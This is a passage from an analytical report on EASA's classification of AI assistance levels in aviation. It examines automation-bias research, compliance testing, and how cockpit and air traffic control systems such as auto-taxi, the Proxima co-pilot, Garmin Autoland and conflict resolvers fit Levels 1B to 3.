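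When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were more likely to resolve the next conflict it missed, which a simple account of overreliance would not predict. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation would fail. Each point of workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. An overloaded controller is therefore a poor backup for automation, even though overload is a common reason to hand tasks to it.

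Students may differ from professionals, but a study in medicine suggests that experience gives only partial protection. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that each group rated correctly fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong:

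| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Asking people for their own judgement first may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public, participants made an identification before an AI system recommended one. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The task differed from those in the flight experiments, so the gap between these figures and 65% can't be attributed to the order of the steps alone.

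Another option is to change the form of support. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with continuous support during the decision in a study of 32 professional pilots. Continuous support helped pilots to think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of support. In their comments, several pilots favoured help with gathering information over a ready-made answer.

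Displaying the system's confidence seems less promising. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. Telling people beforehand which information the aid used improved their performance, but showing confidence estimates beside its recommendations did not. The pilots' associations want AI systems to show their confidence, but an applicant who relied on this as a safeguard would have to demonstrate that it worked.

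### Is EASA's prediction right?

These experiments strongly support EASA's general concern about errors of commission, but they do not establish that the errors become steadily more likely from Level 1B to 2A to 2B, because none of them compared all three levels. The classic aids mostly gave advice or warnings, as a Level 1 system does, and the error rates were already so high that they could not rise much further.

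The definition is also awkward to apply at Level 2. Wrong advice from a 1B system causes harm only if the pilot acts on it, which is plainly an error of commission, but when a 2A system makes a wrong decision and waits for a veto, the pilot's error is doing nothing. A fair comparison would count the share of wrong outputs that take effect, whether the pilot acted on them or failed to veto them.

The share of a system's errors that its pilot misses would not be enough to show which system is safer. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and its pilot misses four of them. A better system makes only two, and its pilot misses both. The pilot's failure rate rises from 40% to 100%, but the number of harmful decisions falls from four to two. If a 2B system with the same error rate as the better system made five times as many decisions, and its pilot also missed every error, ten errors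 would get through. EASA's prediction could mean that pilots will miss a larger share of wrong outputs or that there will be more errors on each flight. The second is more plausible.

### Can an applicant prove compliance?

The objectives on entries are the easiest to check. An applicant can feed the system thousands of wrong entries and count how many it detects (HF-29) and reports (HF-30). An applicant can also inject faults to test diagnosis (HF-31), but this only covers the kinds of faults the testers anticipated.

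HF-26 and HF-27 are harder because the applicant should "minimise the likelihood" of errors, and EASA gives no acceptable rate. Suppose pilots miss 10% of handovers with one display, and the applicant hopes that a new display will halve that. To have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the applicant would need roughly this many handovers with each display:

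(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

That is feasible in a simulator. But several handovers by the same pilot are not independent, so the real number would be higher. Studying errors rarer than 5% would also require far more trials.

Simulators also give people little time to become complacent. In the air traffic experiment in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, controllers worked for eight minutes with high automation and eight with low automation before the malfunctions began. In service, a controller might see months of correct outputs before a wrong one. A good result in a short trial is therefore weak evidence that people will still be vigilant a year later.

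EASA partly covers this with a provision that organisations should continuously assess safety using operational data. This monitoring can reveal a growing habit of accepting every output, for example if pilots' response times shrink from month to month. Wrong outputs that nobody noticed are hard to count this way.

### Training and loss of skill

Training can reduce some of these errors. The two-person crew study also found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some participants to rare failures of an aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

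Users also need the skill to take over. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recalls the phrase "children of the magenta line", which a senior pilot coined for younger colleagues who depended on the autopilot and the coloured route on their displays. Mental skills may be more at risk than manual control. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their instrument scanning and aircraft control had held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

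Level 2 systems would take over more of that mental work. IFATCA (2025) cites International Civil Aviation Organization guidance that changes to air traffic control systems should, where possible, let controllers apply their existing skills. Under a 2A division of tasks, an airline or control centre can schedule regular practice of whatever the system normally does. A 2B user may hand over the hardest tasks when busy, and so get the least practice at the work they would most need to do if the system failed.

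## Cockpit concepts tested against the two categories

EASA says in Issue 02 that, beyond research, it had "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system to use as a reference for its guidance. It illustrates the levels with a radio assistant (1B), an experimental taxi system (2A) and an imaginary co-pilot (2B). Researchers have since built other cockpit assistants and assigned levels to some of them. EASA's classification table and the five questions about goals, decisions, tasks, awareness and dialogue mostly support those levels, though some only under certain conditions. The clearest exception is a diversion assistant that fits 1B better than the 2B level researchers gave it.

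### The radio-frequency suggestion

When a controller tells a flight to change frequency, the radio assistant recognises the new frequency in the call and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio. EASA expects this to reduce the pilot's workload and to help when the audio is poor. The pilot has the goal and makes the decision, and the assistant does one fixed job without conversation.

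EASA allows two versions of the radio-frequency assistant. In one, the assistant displays the frequency and the pilot tunes the radio by hand. In the other, the pilot accepts the frequency and the software sends it to the radio. EASA says the two need different levels of assessment but classifies both as 1B, so an "accept" button that triggers an automatic action does not by itself raise a system to 2A. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical descent assistant, which moves the flaps only after a pilot accepts, could also be 1B.

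The precedent may not extend to flaps. EASA's example is the standby frequency, which pilots have to switch to active before they can talk on it. A wrong standby frequency has no effect until the pilot presses a second button, whereas flaps start moving after the first press.

### Boeing's auto-taxi system

Boeing's system moves an aircraft between the gate and the runway without a pilot steering. In EASA's example, which takes place at Seattle-Tacoma, an aircraft has just landed:

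1. Ground control gives a taxi clearance over the ordinary radio. The system picks out the flight's callsign, reads the clearance back and asks for clarification if necessary.
2. It locates the aircraft on an airport map, plans a route and displays it.
3. The pilots confirm the route, or amend it, and activate the system.
4. The system operates the thrust, steering and brakes. A laser sensor (LIDAR) detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them.
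5. If ground control changes the clearance, the system adjusts the route and reads the change back.
6. The system stops the aircraft at the gate.

The flight keeps its normal crew of two. The pilot who would have steered monitors the system instead, and can take over at any time.

EASA argues for 2A because the system performs a predefined task towards the crew's own goal and never exchanges tasks with them. The only counterargument it raises is the automatic readback, which no pilot approves. Step 5 is at least as important, because EASA describes the crew confirming the original route but doesn't mention them confirming a changed one. EASA lists asking for approval "before execution" among the system's responsibilities, and this may cover changes too. If it doesn't, the pilots can only veto a change.

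The most dangerous change would be permission to cross a runway. The default is safe because the aircraft stops at each holding point unless it is cleared to cross. If the system misheard an instruction to hold as an instruction to cross, the pilots would have little time. International standards generally put the holding point at least 90 metres from the centreline of a large runway with precision landing equipment. An aircraft covers that distance in about 17 seconds at 10 knots, the taxi limit that EASA gives for turns, and in less than 6 seconds at the general limit of 30 knots. The pilots have one advantage over the crew in the automatic landing case, because they heard the clearance themselves and know what the aircraft should do.

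The level could also depend on which parts of the system use machine learning. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a developer whose aircraft stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway with "no pilot input". Only three functions in the system use machine learning: obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. If conventional software controls the braking, the machine-learning part only supplies information, which is Level 0 or 1A. EASA tells applicants to leave out tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, but it also tells them not to split a system into small functions. The second instruction is more useful here because the pilots have to supervise the whole taxi system, whichever component applies the brakes.

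### Proxima, the virtual co-pilot

The AI task force of EASA's Scientific Committee invented Proxima as a co-pilot for a large airliner with a single human pilot. EASA presents it as a first description of what 2B systems might do at their "maximum potential".

Proxima's main end user is the pilot-in-command, and air traffic controllers are a second group. Controllers' work would stay the same, except that they would know they were talking to an AI-based system and would tell the pilot if it seemed to be malfunctioning. This makes them a safety check on Proxima, but they could judge it by little more than radio calls and the aircraft's track.

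EASA divides the pilot's work into four parts and gives Proxima a task in each. The last column of the table below follows from EASA's scenario, in which the pilot is flying by hand.

| Part of the work | What Proxima can do | What remains for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Configure the aircraft, including lowering the landing gear | Control the flight path by hand |
| Navigate | Enter the route in the flight management system | Check the route |
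| Communicate | Handle the radio | Notice errors and settle anything unusual |
| Manage systems | Identify and manage failures | Decide whether to continue the approach |

Proxima would monitor the pilot's actions and the information on the displays to adjust its help. If a decision depended on information that Proxima had but the displays did not show, Proxima would detect the mismatch and respond. It would also estimate the pilot's workload and physical state. EASA's list of possible sensors includes cameras, eye trackers, grip-force sensors in the controls, and sensors that measure sweat, heart activity and brain activity.

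One EASA entry lists brain and heart signals as the input and "control actuations" as the output. EASA gives the purpose as detecting workload, but the entry's literal meaning is that a change in a pilot's brain activity could move the aircraft's controls. An applicant would need a much stronger safety case for a system that did this than for one that only detected workload. Pilots' associations have objected to this sort of monitoring even when it only collects data.

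### An approach to Frankfurt

EASA's scenario is a single-pilot flight from Paris Charles de Gaulle to Frankfurt. It begins during the descent at flight level 100, or about 10,000 feet. During the approach, the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to continue flying by hand and land on runway 25R using the instrument landing system.

EASA says that Proxima would monitor the aircraft and the pilot, and might start a conversation, act on aircraft systems or talk to the controller. It doesn't script the exchange. One version that fits its description would be:

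1. The pilot takes manual control. Proxima identifies the failure and tells the pilot which functions have stopped working.
2. Proxima tells the controller that the aircraft has lost its autopilot, and asks for a longer, straighter approach.
3. The controller assigns a heading. Proxima reads it back and passes it to the pilot, who turns the aircraft.
4. Proxima enters the new route, and the pilot glances at the display to check it.
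5. The aircraft drifts above the correct path. Proxima says so, and the pilot corrects it.
6. Proxima judges that it is time to lower the landing gear, announces this and lowers it. The pilot adjusts the thrust to compensate for the drag.

Only the last step clearly involves the partial authority that separates 2B from 2A. If Proxima waited for the pilot's agreement before lowering the gear, the decision would fit 2A. In EASA's own text, the only decision is the pilot's, to continue the approach. EASA does not say whether Proxima should argue for going around or circling while the pilot adjusts to manual flying, though a human first officer might well suggest either.

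The scenario also may not change the division of work between the pilot and Proxima. When the autopilot fails, the pilot takes over flying from conventional automation, and EASA doesn't say whether Proxima was already handling the radio and the route.

Supervision is a more serious difficulty. EASA chose the scenario to keep the pilot busy with manual flying. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft at 10,000 feet is about 30 nautical miles from Frankfurt's runway, or about nine minutes away at an average of 200 knots. During that time, the pilot has to fly by hand while overseeing the radio, the route, the aircraft's configuration and the management of the failure. Experiments on automation suggest that people are worst at catching a machine's errors when they are overloaded, which is when Proxima is supposed to be most useful.

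Other parts of the case look unfinished. EASA describes the loss of the autopilot, then has Proxima monitor "the still functioning AP". To describe Proxima's benefit, EASA repeats the sentence it wrote for the radio assistant, which says that it helps a pilot confirm a radio frequency when the audio is poor.

On the five questions, Proxima is nevertheless a clear case of 2B, at least while the pilot is well:

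| Question | Auto-taxi | Proxima |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | The crew's | Shared |
| Who decides? | The crew confirms the route, and the system handles obstacles and readbacks | Proxima makes some decisions, which the pilot can override |
| Can the division of tasks change? | No | Yes |
| Is awareness shared? | The system shows its intentions and constraints to the crew | Yes |
| Is there two-way dialogue? | Mostly with the controller, though pilots can request explanations | Yes, including argument and negotiation |

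If the pilot became incapacitated, nobody on board could supervise Proxima. A system that then chose an airport and landed would be at Level 3. EASA classifies a system at the highest level it can reach, so a Proxima that could do this would be Level 3 throughout the flight. Without this ability, Proxima could not replace the second pilot in the emergency for which airlines most need one. EASA's description does not specify how far Proxima would intervene.

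### Assistants built by researchers

HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI assistants in aviation, has produced two cockpit designs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) assigns a level to each. The first helps a single pilot recover from a startling event by indicating which instruments to look at. The paper classifies it as 1B because the pilot remains in charge. It could also be 1A, since directing the pilot's attention organises information without necessarily comparing options.

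The second assistant helps a crew choose another airport when the weather deteriorates or the destination closes. It accounts for fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' onward connections. The crew "remain in charge" but negotiate with the assistant to find the best solution. The paper classifies this assistant as 2B.

The diversion assistant is 1B by EASA's classification table, because it supports a decision that the crew makes and does not carry it out. The paper describes a 2B system as one that can take the initiative, execute tasks and negotiate. The assistant negotiates, but its description does not include executing tasks. The difference would matter to an applicant because the teaming objectives apply to 2B.

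Passengers' connections also make it harder to say whose goal it is, because they matter to the airline but may matter much less to a crew dealing with a storm. If the designers gave connections too much weight, the assistant's recommendations would reflect the airline's preference while appearing to serve the crew's goal. Displaying the drawbacks of each option separately would let the pilots see this.

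The pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* benefited from similar decision support, but they always made the final choice. The experiment is evidence that a good 1B assistant helps pilots, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a 2B system that acts on its own decisions.

The SafeTeam project built a much simpler assistant that predicts unstable approaches. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) says the developers trained the model on flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus, and designed it for the Airbus A320. The assistant uses data collected between 10 and 4 miles before the runway and shows the crew a text message if it predicts an unstable approach. It fits Level 1A because it gives no recommendation.

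Many airlines require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet, about 3 nautical miles from the runway. At 140 knots, a prediction made at 4 miles would leave only about 26 seconds to correct the approach before that point. An earlier prediction would leave more time but would probably be less accurate.

According to CORDIS, the project planned to test the assistant with several crews in a cockpit simulator at the Technical University of Munich. In focus groups, pilots doubted they needed it, because they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do. The UK Civil Aviation Authority judged the technology promising but still in a "discovery phase", with gaps in its operational use, human factors and readiness for certification.

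The pilots' objection is a good one, since crews rarely go around from an unstable approach. The weak point seems to be deciding to go around more than noticing the problem. A 1B version could recommend a go-around, and a 2A version could start one unless a pilot vetoed it. The 2A version would do more about the problem, but a false alarm would cause an unnecessary go-around, which has its own risks.

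FOR-DEC AI, a newer assistant from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, also leaves decisions to the crew. It organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. It is named after a decision-making method that many crews learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Kairós says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which makes this a 1B system. Ryan reports that EASA selected it as one of 10 finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its September 2026 conference. Conference attendees voted on the winners, so the results reflect their interest in the entries rather than an assessment of safety.

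Manufacturers have gone further in flight tests. In a project that ended in 2020, Airbus used cameras and image-recognition software to automate taxiing, take-off and landing. FLYER describes an A350 doing all three while both pilots held their hands over the controls. If the pilots could check each decision before it took effect, the system would be 2A. But the test is weak evidence of how crews would supervise the system in normal service, because test pilots with their hands over the controls are far more alert than most crews could be every day, and a system that needed that much attention would save an airline little work.

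AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports flight tests of two AI cockpit algorithms intended for a version of the Rafale due in the 2030s. EASA's levels do not apply to them because EASA does not certify military aircraft.

### Flying with fewer pilots

The main commercial reason for a virtual co-pilot is to employ fewer human co-pilots. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA expected in its earlier AI roadmap that large airliners would fly with a single pilot by 2030 and fully autonomously by 2035. An EU research call listed on CORDIS describes AI-powered co-piloting as potentially significant for the transition to single-pilot flying.

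EASA has studied extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which one pilot flies the whole way. Both would require changes to the law. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) note in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that commercial flights currently need two pilots on any jet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

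Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, given new procedures and training. Pilots' associations disagree. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) says eMCO is meant to extend flying-time limits by giving pilots longer rests in flight, and that removing a trained professional from the flight deck could reduce safety. Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers would have a cheaper aircraft to sell and pilots could lose jobs.

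The study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), compared eMCO with ordinary two-pilot flying. Researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed the industry and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The planned solo periods lasted 120 to 150 minutes, whereas the "controlled rest" that pilots on two-person crews may already take in their seats is limited to 45 minutes.

Most of the difficulties arose when the resting pilot had to return early:

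- Crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because one of them had just woken up and partly because that pilot had missed so much of the flight. The researchers had not given them a procedure for the handover.
- The experiment on sleep did not find that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, affected crews' performance. Earlier studies suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes.
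- In the experiments on equipment failures, most participants struggled to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of the action for a fixed recovery period. They considered it especially unrealistic if the woken pilot was the captain.

Planned handovers went more smoothly, but Rutten and colleagues advise caution because few pilots took part.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as two-pilot flying. It named five areas of concern: monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. EASA had opened a rulemaking task on eMCO (RMT.0739) but has since redirected its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. Any move to smaller crews would depend on how well this "Smart Cockpit" technology performed in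 normal service.

AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) calls this a temporary pause and attributes it partly to opposition from unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association. It predicts that Airbus will continue its research. The unions may have had some influence, but the safety finding alone is enough to explain the decision.

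The study took current cockpits as its reference and did not test a 2B system. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems that would support the handovers. A good assistant might help with some of the five concerns by cross-checking the pilot's entries, detecting drowsiness and giving a waking pilot an accurate account of the past two hours.

A Level 2 assistant cannot solve all of these problems. If the lone pilot goes to the toilet for five minutes, an airliner at 480 knots travels 40 nautical miles with nobody in a position to override the system. Unless someone wakes the other pilot, the system is effectively operating at Level 3 during that time. Drowsiness creates the same gap less obviously, because a pilot who is half asleep can't meaningfully supervise anything. Describing reduced-crew flying as a use for 2B therefore understates what the machine would have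 to do.

Under EASA's new direction, a smart cockpit would put the assistant beside two pilots, but the agency's teaming objectives mostly describe one end user and one system. Designers would have to decide whose instruction the assistant should follow if the pilots disagree, and how both pilots learn that it has taken over a task from one of them.

### A landing system without an AI level

Garmin's emergency Autoland can already take over from an incapacitated pilot and land the aircraft, which Proxima's description does not promise. It is for small aircraft, often with one pilot. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, and it can also activate itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It then picks an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces its plan over the radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

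Going by Garmin's descriptions, Autoland is conventional software, so it has no AI level. A radio assistant that only suggests a number has one because it uses machine learning to recognise speech. If Autoland also used machine learning, EASA's table would put it at Level 3B, because a passenger with no training cannot check its choice of airport or take over the controls. It would be at Level 3A if a capable pilot were on board to step in.

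Regulators continue to approve Autoland for more aircraft. *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO* (AirPro News, 2026) reported the approval for one turboprop, and *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reported another on 30 September. EASA has certified an aircraft that can land without a pilot, but its guidance for AI still does not cover the most safety-critical functions. This is because engineers can trace a conventional program's behaviour to written requirements, whereas a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data.

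Proposed Issue 03 brings symbolic AI into scope but is unlikely to change Autoland's status. According to mefby, the draft distinguishes traditional programs, in which engineers wrote the rules by hand, from systems that draw their own inferences from a knowledge base.

The system's first use in a real emergency, in December 2025, also raised a question of authority. A King Air on its way to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure, and Autoland activated. Autoland is designed for a cockpit with no qualified pilot available, but according to the aircraft's operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They left the system engaged and monitored it because of the icing, the mountains and the uncertainty about what had failed.

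A manufacturer could use this kind of automation to avoid Proxima's problem with incapacitation. A 2B assistant would help the pilot during the flight, and a separate conventional system would land the aircraft if the pilot stopped responding. If EASA accepted the two as separate systems, the assistant could stay at Level 2. The designers would still have to decide which system detects incapacitation and what the assistant does once the landing system takes over.

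### Which systems are near approval

No EASA-approved cockpit system is publicly known to be 2A or 2B. The first candidates for approval were Level 1 systems. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected the agency's framework to allow a Level 1 certification in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first uses would likely be runway-overrun alerts, followed by the detection of other traffic.

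Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects nearby aircraft and birds for a single pilot. It was due for certification by early 2025. A system that only shows a pilot where the traffic is would be Level 1A.

Plans for newer technology also start with assistance. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first targets of Airbus's agreement with the French AI company. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA likewise expects near-term uses of AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic". The auto-taxi system is the most developed public candidate for 2A, but EASA still described it as experimental in Issue 02.

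| System | What it does | Level given | Level the text implies | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio assistant | Suggests a frequency for the pilot to accept | 1B, by EASA | 1B | Whether automatic action after acceptance stays at 1B for equipment such as flaps |
| Boeing auto-taxi | Follows a taxi route that the crew has confirmed | 2A, by EASA | 2A if the crew also approves changes, otherwise arguably 2B | Automatic readbacks, changed clearances, and how to count parts without machine learning |
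| Proxima | Shares the work of a single pilot | 2B, by EASA | 2B while the pilot can supervise | Whether landing after the pilot's incapacitation would make it Level 3 |
| HAIKU startle assistant | Directs a pilot to the relevant instruments | 1B, by HAIKU | 1A or 1B | Whether directing attention supports analysis or a decision |
| HAIKU diversion assistant | Negotiates a new destination with the crew | 2B, by HAIKU | 1B | Whether negotiation counts without any authority to act |
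| SafeTeam approach assistant | Predicts an unstable approach | None found | 1A | Little, unless it begins to recommend a go-around |
| FOR-DEC AI | Compares options and shows uncertainty | None found | 1B | Little, if the crew makes every decision |
| Airbus self-landing A350 | Taxies, takes off and lands using cameras | None found | 2A or 2B | Whether pilots can check each decision before it takes effect |
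| Garmin Autoland | Chooses an airport and lands without a pilot | None | None, because it is conventional software | Which level would apply to a version with machine learning and a conscious pilot |

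## Air traffic control concepts tested against the two categories

A pilot can overrule a cockpit assistant by moving a lever, but a controller who overrules one has to call the pilot of an aircraft that may be 100 miles away, on a frequency that other aircraft are using. This difference affects how useful the power to intervene is. It matters less often than EASA's categories suggest, because few air traffic projects clearly belong in Level 2A or 2B. Most give advice, which is Level 1, and the most ambitious let software run a simulated sector with no human partner.

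### What differs from a cockpit

Every instruction from the ground goes to a pilot, who can refuse a clearance the aircraft cannot safely follow, so even an instruction that software sends automatically gets some human scrutiny. But the pilot knows much less about the surrounding traffic than about the aircraft and the weather ahead, and may have no way to tell that a descent leads towards another aircraft.

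Controllers on the ground also work in teams. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes controllers who each run one sector and are responsible for handing aircraft over safely to the next. Supervisors monitor the overall flow and watch for emergencies. One assistant could therefore serve an executive controller, a planner and a supervisor, and affect a neighbouring controller who has never used it. EASA includes both the controller and the room supervisor among the people who need explanations from the system. The applicant lists a level of teaming for each of them, but the system as a whole gets a single AI level.

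Controllers commonly hand over their position after an hour or two, so the end user can change while aircraft are still in flight. The departing controller briefs the replacement. If the departing controller had rejected a proposed descent because a pilot had reported turbulence below, a 2B system would have that reason on record, but the replacement would not know about the proposal or the objection unless told. The teaming objectives cover the picture that the person and the system share, but not what happens to it when another controller takes over.

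### Approving a change to people, procedures and equipment

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, installing an assistant changes a control centre's "functional system", which includes staff and procedures as well as equipment. The air traffic service provider has to assess the safety of the complete change. According to SafeTeam Consortium, the provider would also validate and approve the assistant under its own safety management system, whereas EASA describes approval by the competent authority. The two accounts are compatible, because the provider notifies the authority of a change and the authority decides whether to review it. If the authority reviews the change, the provider needs its approval before putting the change into service.

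A manufacturer can sell a certified cockpit system to many airlines, but an assistant accepted at one control centre still needs a new safety argument at the next, because the sectors, procedures and staffing differ. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 reduces some of this repetition by introducing certificates and declarations for the equipment itself. Equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart generally needs a certificate from EASA. The air traffic service provider must then show that the certified equipment works safely with its own people and procedures.

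Human factors have a weaker regulatory basis in air traffic control than in aircraft certification. EASA found no equivalent in Regulation 2017/373 of CS 25.1302, the flight-deck rule on crew errors. The regulation's human-factors provisions cover matters such as fatigue, stress and rostering. A safety assessment must include the people a change affects, but it need not cover whether a display is easy to understand. For now, EASA refers applicants to assessment methods from Eurocontrol and the European research programme SESAR. Its AI objectives would therefore have to cover more human-factors requirements for a control room than for a cockpit.

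The initial limit on critical uses is also stricter for ground systems than for aircraft. In EASA's table of assurance levels, software assurance level 2 for air traffic management is in the same column as level C for aircraft, but EASA will accept machine learning at level C and not at software level 2. This could rule out a conflict resolver unless its provider can show that other protections, such as separate conflict alerts and the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment, keep the effects of an error small.

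### EASA's own examples

EASA gives four air traffic examples in its overview of how each level would affect human factors:

- **1A:** a conflict probe that analyses an aircraft's climb when a controller checks the intermediate levels.
- **1B:** a better final approach sequence in an arrival manager, the software that works out the order and timing of landings.
- **2A:** conflict detection and resolution.
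- **3B:** fully autonomous control of a sector.

There is no air traffic example at 2B. EASA expects the existing air traffic regulations to "open the path" to both 2A and 2B, with some changes to the supporting material. For flight operations, it expects 2B to require revised rules on procedures and crews. This difference is odd, because a digital controller that shared a sector with a person would change procedures and staffing at least as much as a virtual co-pilot would.

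Arrival sequencing fits 1B because the software proposes an order and the controllers carry it out by assigning speeds and headings. But if a controller in one sector swaps two aircraft, colleagues further along have to rework their plans. The authority to depart from the sequence may therefore belong to the team more than to any one controller, and an applicant would need to say who can exercise it.

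HAIKU, the EU project behind two of the cockpit assistants, has a similar tool for the control tower that suggests an order for take-offs and landings. By the same reasoning, it is Level 1B as long as the tower controller makes the choice. When arrivals are 6 nautical miles apart at 140 knots, the controller has about two and a half minutes between landings to fit in a departure. A suggestion that appears in the last 20 seconds leaves the controller too little time to judge it, so it no longer works as advice.

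EASA's label for conflict resolution is the most doubtful, because "resolution" could mean suggesting a manoeuvre or ordering one.

### One conflict at four levels

Take two airliners at flight level 370, or about 37,000 feet, each travelling at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute). Aircraft A is flying east and will reach a crossing point in eight minutes. Aircraft B is flying north and will reach the same point 30 seconds later, so it will be 4 miles short when A gets there. For two aircraft at the same speed on tracks at right angles, the closest distance is that gap divided by the square root of 2:

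4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8 nautical miles

The minimum separation is 5 miles, so somebody has to act. The resolver's solution is to descend B by 1,000 feet. The descent takes a minute at a moderate rate. With another minute allowed for the message, the pilot's reply and the start of the manoeuvre, the clearance has to go out within about six minutes.

The same resolver, with the same calculation, can sit at four of EASA's levels:

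| Level | Who chooses the descent | Who sends the clearance | Who may reassign aircraft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | The controller, from a list that also offers a turn | The controller, by radio | Nobody, because the controller has both aircraft |
| 2A | The resolver, which displays its choice and waits four minutes for a veto | The resolver, by data link | Nobody under the normal division, though the controller can take over |
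| 2B | The resolver, for aircraft in its care | The resolver, which tells the controller as it does so | The controller or the resolver, during operation |
| 3A | The resolver, for all the traffic | The resolver | The resolver returns B to the controller with an alert if it finds no safe solution |

A version in which the controller clicks "accept" and the software transmits the clearance falls between the first two rows. EASA's text supports either 1B or 2A, as it does for the cockpit assistant that moves the flaps. The right to reassign B does not determine the level by itself. If the controller could pass B to the resolver and take it back, but still had to approve every clearance, 2A would fit the classification table better because the controller would keep full authority.

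The veto at 2A looks much more usable here than in the landing example, because the controller has minutes to study the proposal, whereas the pilot had at most 16 seconds. But the controller must also handle all the other traffic in those minutes. If a resolver made a proposal every two minutes and each took 45 seconds to check properly, checking would take more than a third of the controller's time. Skimming the proposals would save that time but lose much of the protection the veto provides.

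Intervening is harder once the clearance has gone out. Suppose B has been descending for 20 seconds, and is already more than 300 feet down, when the controller notices a third aircraft at flight level 360. The controller has to find a gap on the radio, give a new instruction, hear it read back and wait for the aircraft to respond. At 2B, where some clearances go out before the controller has seen them, "the ability to intervene in every action" means the ability to issue another clearance, with the same delay.

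### Dividing the traffic by aircraft

Software could also handle whole flights instead of particular tasks. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), Gijs de Rooij and colleagues examined assigning each flight to either the controller or the automation. Routine flights, such as those that cross the sector at a constant level, are the obvious candidates for automation.

Whether this division is fixed depends on how flights are assigned. EASA's allocation patterns refer to tasks, and a rule such as "the system controls every level overflight from entry to exit" assigns a task in advance, even though the aircraft it applies to change every few minutes. The controller can tell from the flight plan who will have the aircraft, so the pattern is predefined and fits 2A. If the software can return a flight halfway across the sector because it has become difficult, or offer to take another because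 the controller seems busy, the controller can no longer predict the division from the plan, which makes the pattern dynamic.

A fixed rule is hard to keep because a pilot on a routine flight may ask to go round a storm or report a sick passenger. Either the software handles the situation, which requires abilities far beyond routine control, or the controller has to take the flight back at an unplanned moment, just when it needs attention.

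Conflicts also involve two aircraft, and the two may have different owners. Sixteen aircraft make 120 pairs:

| Flights given to the software | Pairs both with the software | Pairs both with the controller | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 28 | 28 | 64 |
| 12 of 16 | 66 | 6 | 48 |

Handing over three-quarters of the traffic still leaves 40% of the pairs mixed. The share of actual conflicts that are mixed should be lower, because a sensible rule would give the software the flights least likely to meet others. But one partner needs to be responsible for each mixed conflict, or both may act on it. In the example above, the software might descend B to flight level 360 while the controller descends A to the same level, which would leave the two aircraft in conflict 1,000 feet lower.

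A designer could settle this with a fixed rule that the software's flights always give way. The controller could then expect those flights to move aside. The rule would also make a "routine" flight more likely to need a manoeuvre, which would use some extra fuel.

### Assistants that advise

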